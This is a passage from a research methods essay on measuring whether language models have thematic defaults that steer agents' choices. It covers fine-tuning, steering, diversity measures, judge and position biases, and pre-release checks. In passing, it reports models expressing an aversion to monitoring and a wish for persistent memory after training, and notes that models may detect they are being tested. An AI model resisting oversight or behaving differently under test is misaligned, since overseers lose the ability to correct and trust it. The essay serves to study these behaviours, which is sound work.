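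Even a reliable gap between two models wouldn't establish its cause, since the models differ in much more than how often they write about the sea. The last two rows compare the same model with its default weakened and strengthened. Its choices differ by 18 points between the two conditions, with a standard error of 4.8, which is the best evidence in the table that the default influences the choice.

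These calculations treat the trials as independent. If the researchers had run 20 pairs ten times each, and runs of the same pair had been correlated at 0.2, the standard error on the 62 per cent would have been 5.7 points. Writing more tasks is therefore better than repeating a few.

### Changing the default

A prompt is the easiest way to change a default, but it can also suggest which option to choose. A model told that it loves the sea would presumably pick the ferry, much as Gilg and colleagues' cheese instruction shifted choices toward cheese. That would show that the model follows instructions, but it would be weak evidence about the model's defaults.

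Steering has a similar problem if the direction comes from the model's choices, as it did in Gilg and colleagues' experiments. For this test, researchers would need a direction derived from free writing about the sea, and a random direction of the same size for comparison. They should also steer both ways. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, steering against it could completely determine the choice, while steering toward it made little difference. They attribute this to the model already valuing most harmless tasks highly, which left little room to increase that value.

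Fine-tuning changes the default most directly, and *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) provides a good template. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents about people who use chatbots. All four sets covered the same 1,625 scenarios and differed only in the users' main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. The models then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return part of it.

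Models trained on documents about helpful users sent more to strangers than models trained on documents about exploitative users. But both groups sent more than the original model when they had no record of the other player's behaviour. If Kumar and colleagues had compared only the models trained on exploitative users with the original, they might have concluded that such training makes a model more generous. The matched training set makes the result interpretable. In a study of the sea, the matched set would be documents set inland, with the same genres, tasks and lengths.

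Fine-tuning can also change more than researchers intend. The documents about exploitative users raised the model's scores for antagonistic personality traits as well. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on claims of consciousness led models to express an aversion to monitoring and a desire for persistent memory, though the training text mentioned neither. Researchers should therefore check both that the model now writes more about the sea and that it hasn't changed in unrelated ways. If its free writing shifts but its choices don't, that would be evidence against the third claim, at least for that theme.

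### When an early choice fixes later ones

A lean of 12 points above an even split often has a minor effect on the finished work, but the effect is larger when later choices depend on the first. Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a project, and the default directly affects only the first. If the agent has then read enough to decide the other nine on their merits, and those split evenly, the sea options get 51.2 per cent of all choices. If the other nine follow from the first, as the choice of a database follows from the choice of a language, the sea options get 62 per cent. That is 12 points above an even split instead of 1.2, from the same initial bias.

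Models can stick with one option even when another is equally good. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 100 times in search of gold. Each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time, so sticking with one was no worse than switching. At temperature 0, the models chose the same planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. Recording only the first move would have been misleading, because the models nearly always started with planet X, yet their choices across runs were divided much more evenly. Many runs must therefore have settled on planet Y.

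Agents doing more realistic work show signs of the same effect. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that models did worse when an ambiguous request came before its clarification than when the clarification came first, although they ended up with the same information. Performance dropped most on coding tasks, because the models had already built early assumptions into the program's structure. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared a history of failed searches with a neutral history of similar length, and its results suggest that the failed searches themselves can keep an agent pursuing a bad approach.

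Runs can also agree because they read similar documents. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a Llama 3.1 70B agent ten times on each of 100 research questions. On questions where the model's activations at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the runs varied less in length. But the similarity of the documents that the runs had read predicted this variation better, and once the researchers accounted for the documents' full text, the activations did not improve the prediction. If every run of the museum task picks the ferry, this might be because every run opened a file about the ferry first. Shuffling the files would help to rule this out.

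### What the measures miss

When an agent proposes its own subtasks, researchers commonly use four kinds of measure to tell whether two proposals are the same.

| Measure | Two plans count as alike if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | they share runs of words | the same goal in different words |
| Embedding distance | their embeddings are close | a small change that reverses the goal, such as "add" to "remove" |
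| Entropy over meanings | they fall in the same group | which group is the common one |
| Labels from a judge model | the judge gives them the same label | the judge's own leanings |

Chen and colleagues compared three of these measures on 5,809 sets of ten answers. The correlations between the measures' diversity scores ranged from 0.39, for word overlap and a judge model, to 0.65, for word overlap and embeddings. Each measure gave very stable results when the researchers split the prompts in half, so the disagreement comes from the measures picking up different kinds of variety, not from random noise.

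Chen and colleagues' word-overlap measure can overstate the diversity of short goals. It detects only shared runs of five to twelve words, so it scores any answer shorter than five words as completely original, even if another answer is identical. Ten agents that all wrote "Add more tests" would get a perfect score for diversity. This hardly affected Chen and colleagues' results, because most of the answers they studied were longer than 100 words.

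Results from embeddings depend on what the embedding model was built to capture. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. When the embeddings represented meaning, the average distance between essays was almost identical for people (0.825) and models (0.824). When they represented style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

Entropy over meanings fits this test best. As *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes it, software groups answers that imply one another, then measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. It agrees only weakly with word-based measures, which *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) argues is to be expected because it counts ideas. The measure should be applied to an agent's plans rather than its code. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*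 (2026) left programming tasks out of its own implication-based measure because implication isn't meaningful for program text.

The entropy depends heavily on how the plans are grouped. If seven of ten plans add tests, two write documentation and one speeds up the pages, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If the software splits the seven into four plans for unit tests and three for integration tests, it rises to 1.85. Swapping the number of testing and documentation plans would leave the entropy at 1.16, although the model's default would be different. A measure of variety can't show which themes a model favors, so the test also needs labels for the themes.

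Researchers should also test any score on data that contains no effect, because some scores look impressive even then. For example, Ko and Geiping's basin separation score is above 1 for any data.

### Order, judges and settings

An option's position can easily affect the model's choice more than its theme does. In the invented example, the model might have picked the sea option in 80 of 100 trials when it came first and 44 of 100 when it came second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.24. Half the difference between them, 0.81, is the effect of position, and their average, 0.57, is the effect of the theme. A researcher who always listed the sea option first would have reported a rate of 80 per cent, which combines both effects.

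A model's position bias can change with the task, so it isn't safe to measure it once and subtract it everywhere. In Wang and colleagues' task-choice experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing between questions, but the first by 196 points when choosing between professional tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked a model to compare pairs of political statements in both orders, and found a lean toward the second statement in one study and almost none in another.

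Judge models are also sensitive to order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge. Judges also disagree about how varied a set of answers is. When Chen and colleagues had five models rate the variety of the same 95 sets, all five gave the same score to only 5 per cent of them. Gemini 3 Flash, their main judge, gave scores 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the others did on a five-point scale.

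The matched pairs mostly avoid this problem because the agent states its choice, so no judge has to interpret it. A judge is needed when agents invent their own subtasks. Suppose half of an agent's proposals actually involve the sea, and the judge misses 2 per cent of those but wrongly counts 10 per cent of the others. The measured share would be 54 per cent, and the four-point lean towards the sea would come entirely from the judge's errors. Comparison with the control model reveals such an error if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. Having people label a sample would be a better check.

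The system prompt may matter even more than the judge. Across three small models, Chen and colleagues' prompts raised the average variety score from 1.92 to 3.43 without changing the weights, though the quality score fell from 3.72 to 3.30. The test should therefore use several prompts that operators actually write.

Temperature can make a lean look much stronger or weaker. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, the raw scores of the permitted tokens determine its ranking of the options. The usual temperature formula then applies, so a 62 per cent lean in a single pair at temperature 1 becomes 73 per cent at 0.5 and 56 per cent at 2. The formula doesn't apply to the pooled figure. If the model always chooses the sea in 62 of the 100 pairs and never in the other 38, changing the temperature may change nothing. Models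 that reason before they answer don't follow the formula either, since temperature also affects the reasoning.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this threatens choice experiments less than most, because the models must do the work they choose and because it isn't obvious which answer the researchers want. The second reason is better, since the first assumes that the models have preferences between tasks, which the experiment is supposed to find out. Matched pairs make the "right" answer even harder to guess, and if each trial is a separate conversation, the model can't detect that the sea recurs across trials.

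### Probes that create what they find

A question can also produce the pattern it was meant to detect. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, an informal project described in a forum post, tried to map the states DeepSeek V3 settles into. Its author gave the model the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and, at the end of each, asked it to "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now". The author then turned the answers into embeddings, compressed these to 50 dimensions and applied four clustering methods. All four found five clusters, which the author tentatively took to be attractors.

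A simple classifier could often predict from a conversation which cluster the answer would fall into (kappa 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the answer depends on the conversation, but the dependence may be fairly trivial. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and the author links these to a cluster labelled "sensual / embodied". Another label, "non-English", referred only to the language used.

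One commenter objected that the probe question was heavily shaping the answers and suggested trying a very different one, such as "Describe your current processing state." If the clusters then disappeared, the project would have mapped how conversations combine with a request for feelings, rather than anything about the model itself. The author welcomed the suggestion, but the post reports no results from it. The objection seems right, and using four clustering methods doesn't answer it, because all four worked on answers to the same question. The project also asked the question only once per conversation and never let the model continue, so it couldn't show that the model would stay in a state or return to it after a disturbance.

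The sea test has the same weakness, since seeing two options side by side may lead a model to make a comparison it would never make at work. Slama and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so that stating a preference couldn't prime the model to act on it. For the sea test, researchers could test versions with the options in a question, in the museum's notes or nowhere. If the model favours one option only when asked to choose, the question probably caused the preference.

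### Checks before a release

A developer could run a reduced version of this test on each new model, with the previous model as the control:

1. Run a fixed set of open prompts on both models, with the system prompts that customers use, and list the themes whose share has changed.
2. Give both models matched pairs for those themes, in both orders.
3. Make the other option steadily more useful until the model picks it half the time.
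4. Give agents loosely worded jobs with no suggested options, and count the subtasks they choose.
5. If a lean persists, weaken the theme and see whether the choices change.

The third check matters most to users, because it measures how much usefulness the model gives up to follow its lean. Suppose each extra point on a ten-point usefulness scale moves the log-odds by 0.25. A lean of 0.49 would then make the model indifferent between a sea page and a railway page that is about two points more useful. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar test in which following a preference could cost coins. Models sometimes passed up the option that would have made them more productive at their task, though the paper notes that in some runs they may simply have been choosing between more and fewer coins.

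Even if a model has no leans at all, a developer who tests 20 themes at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks significant, so any lean needs confirming on new pairs. Testing the simple choices is unlikely to cost too much. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls for their whole study of 20 models, although they cut the professional tasks short. Letting agents finish the jobs in the fourth check would cost considerably more.
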